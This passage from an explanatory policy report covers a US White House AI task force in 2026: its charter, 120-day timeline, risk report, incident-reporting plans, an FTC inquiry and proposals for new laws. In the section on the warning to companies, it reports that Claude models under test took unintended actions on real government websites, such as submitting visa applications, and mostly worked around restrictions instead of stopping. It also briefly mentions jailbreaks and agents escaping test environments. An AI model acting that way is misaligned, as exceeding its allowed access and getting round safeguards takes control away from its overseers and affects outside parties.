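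However, Trump did not mention the AI Force in the passages of the announcement that ABC News and Fortune quoted, and neither did Clayton in the remarks that Political Wire relayed. Reporters and readers therefore seem to have made the link themselves, and they were very likely right that Trump regarded the two as the same idea. He seems to have settled the details late, though, since on 29 September he was still considering a 10-person board rather than a task force.

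| | Post of 19 September | Super Intelligence Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American lead | Stay ahead of China and everyone else | "Continues to lead the World" |
| Importance of AI | The next Industrial Revolution or internet, but larger | Bigger than both, as "many say" |
| Treatment of the industry | No wish to "hinder or stifle" it | No new laws or rules discussed at the first meeting |
| Harm | "Looking for BAD" through the existing justice system | Protecting Americans' interests; a reporting system; a warning to companies |
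| Model | The Space Force | None named |
| Czar | Promised soon | Clayton, who kept his existing job |
| Members and reporting line | None given | Named officials, reporting to Trump and his chief of staff |
| Deadline | None | 120 days |
| Consultation | None mentioned | Consumers, religious organisations, companies and others |

The economic ambition survived almost unchanged, including the references to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and so did the reliance on existing law. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that by 19 October the task force was concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. In September Trump had named only the criminal and civil courts, and Ferguson's presence adds a regulator.

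The comparison with the Space Force disappeared. It had been the main reason for thinking that Trump wanted a seventh branch of the military. Military work on drones went ahead separately in the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced on 30 September. The Pentagon still has a seat on the task force through Michael, but his known job there is to collect reports from companies.

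The biggest addition was coordination, which Trump had not mentioned in September when he wrote about the AI Force and the czar, but which became the stated purpose of the body he set up. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had argued for a coordinator in the White House. The coordinator Trump chose runs a different agency and has to do the job part-time.

The list of people to consult was also new, and it surprisingly included religious organisations. They have little to offer on how to secure a model, but they can reach many voters who are uneasy about AI, and Trump announced the task force a month before the midterm elections.

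### When the 120 days began

Political Wire, quoting The Wall Street Journal on 3 October, reported that the task force would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to decide the federal government's responsibilities. If the 120 days ran from the announcement on 4 October, they would end on 1 February 2027.

The 120-day period seems to have started later. The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter, which began the period, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Stan gives the same starting point. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027, and 53 days had passed by 7 December.

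A charter of this kind records what the members have agreed to do and sets a timetable that outsiders can hold them to, but it gives them no money or legal authority.

### The first meeting

At the October meeting the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to cover three areas:

- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** AI can find weaknesses in the computers that run hospitals, banks or water supplies.
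- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes, as when the same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen.
- **Model control and accountability.** This covers whether a company can keep its model within limits, and presumably who answers for the damage if it cannot.

Model control is the area closest to Amodei's warning. Its inclusion is mildly encouraging for people who share his fears, because Trump's officials were asking for advice on a danger that Trump had called a hoax a month earlier.

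The choice of advisers is less encouraging for them. Kratsios and Sacks co-chair the council, and Sacks had blamed much of the alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The council's industry members know how AI companies work, but a reader of the report would want to know who wrote the chapter on model control and whether anyone disagreed. The council is an advisory committee with outside members, so the law on open meetings does apply to it, with exceptions for secrets, and the public may learn more from its discussions than from the task force's.

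Stan wrote, citing a Bloomberg report of the White House's account, that participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton told CNBC the next day that the meeting had been "very good" and that it built on the accord. The working group he runs with Cairncross at least means someone in government can follow up on the accord, though its members cannot punish a company for ignoring a voluntary promise.

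#### The warning to the companies

That week the task force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". Stan said the group's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications while being tested.

Anthropic had disclosed on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The visa applications were presumably among these incidents, and the complaint about delay suggests the officials thought Anthropic had told them too late.

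Michael's reporting system is meant to solve this problem. Companies would use it to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. The idea is sensible because if one company finds that its agents can escape a common kind of test environment, its rivals need to know quickly. Companies may be more willing to share that information through the government than to admit weaknesses to one another.

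The consequences for a company that does not report are less clear. In the sentence Stan quoted, the officials gave no number of days for reporting. By contrast, a law California passed in 2025 generally gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The task force can still put pressure on a company, because Michael's department can stop buying from it and Ferguson's commission can investigate it. Earlier in the year, the administration had shown that it was willing to act against Anthropic.

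### Reactions to Clayton

Clayton had only recently become director of national intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee held his confirmation hearing on 15 July. A lawyer by training, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, in Trump's first term and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had done little work on AI in those jobs, but a good deal on disclosure, audits and boards of directors, the tools the accord relies on.

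Gold reported on 19 October that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks so far in Washington". One person called him "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". The praise came four days after the first meeting, before the task force had produced anything, so it can only have concerned Clayton's manner and reputation.

His appointment also avoided the financial conflicts that an investor or AI executive would have brought to the job. But Clayton has another full-time job, overseeing the intelligence agencies during a war with Iran, which leaves him limited time for AI companies.

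It is also somewhat awkward for an intelligence chief to supervise American businesses. The choice will seem natural to people who worry about Chinese spies stealing models, but those who share Klippenstein's fear of secrecy will notice that the person coordinating AI policy spends most of the working day on classified matters. Clayton's first public steps, a television interview and a published list of risks to study, were reasonably open.

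### Work since October

Much less is known about what the task force did after its first meeting. In early December Giella credited it with new guidance on AI compliance. But the Justice Department published that guidance, apparently in the name of its own Super Intelligence task force. The department already had a group of lawyers challenging state AI laws, and the renaming order would have applied to that group too. The guidance may therefore have had nothing to do with Clayton.

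The advisers' risk report, Michael's reporting system and the working group on the accord were still promises when reporters described them in October. More than half of the 120 days remained on 7 December, so it would be unfair to call the task force a failure on those grounds.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

One task force member's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, was already investigating the companies that the task force wanted to work with. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said that the inquiry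 could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The commission opened the inquiry in the summer, so it cannot have been the task force's idea, but it is the clearest example of the task force's preferred approach of using existing law. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work and its own records show that they do not, the commission can treat the claim as deceptive without any law that mentions AI.

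Ferguson's two roles create a difficulty because Michael wants companies to report incidents early and candidly, while Ferguson's commission is looking for evidence about incidents. A company lawyer who reads both requests will ask whether a report to Michael could end up in Ferguson's case file. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report many of their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and does not pass the reports to the regulator for punishment. The task force could copy this arrangement, but its leaders would have to make their warning less threatening.

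Two of the four officials leading the task force gave Anthropic more reason for caution. Michael had been the public face of the Pentagon's fight with the company, and Ferguson's commission was investigating Anthropic. OpenAI had also received a subpoena, so the inquiry was not aimed at Anthropic alone.

### Proposals for new laws

The task force's decision to work with existing law left people who wanted new ones to take their case to Congress. Amodei did so in November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined legislation for the companies with the most advanced models:

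- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

The waiting period targets the process that had worried Amodei most in September, in which AI systems speed up the creation of their successors. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to develop another until May at the earliest, which would give them time to find out whether the new model was trustworthy. Amodei did not propose a general pause.

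Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is somewhat convincing for the assessments and testing, because a company with thousands of employees can absorb compliance costs more easily than a start-up can. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would most affect whichever company had just built the strongest model, often Anthropic. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, whose models are less likely to need such rules.

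Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a disclosure framework. Like Michael's reporting system, disclosure addresses the government's dependence on what companies choose to tell it. It also fits Trump's promise not to stifle the industry better than a power to stop training would.

Sanders asked for the most. Giella reported that in the first week of December he declared AI a "national emergency" and again called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Only the president can declare a national emergency with legal effect, so Sanders's declaration was a way of getting attention.

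None of these proposals had become law by 7 December. The task force's 120 days end almost six weeks after Democrats take control of the House on 3 January. If Clayton and his colleagues decide by then that existing law is not enough, they will need Democratic votes to change it.
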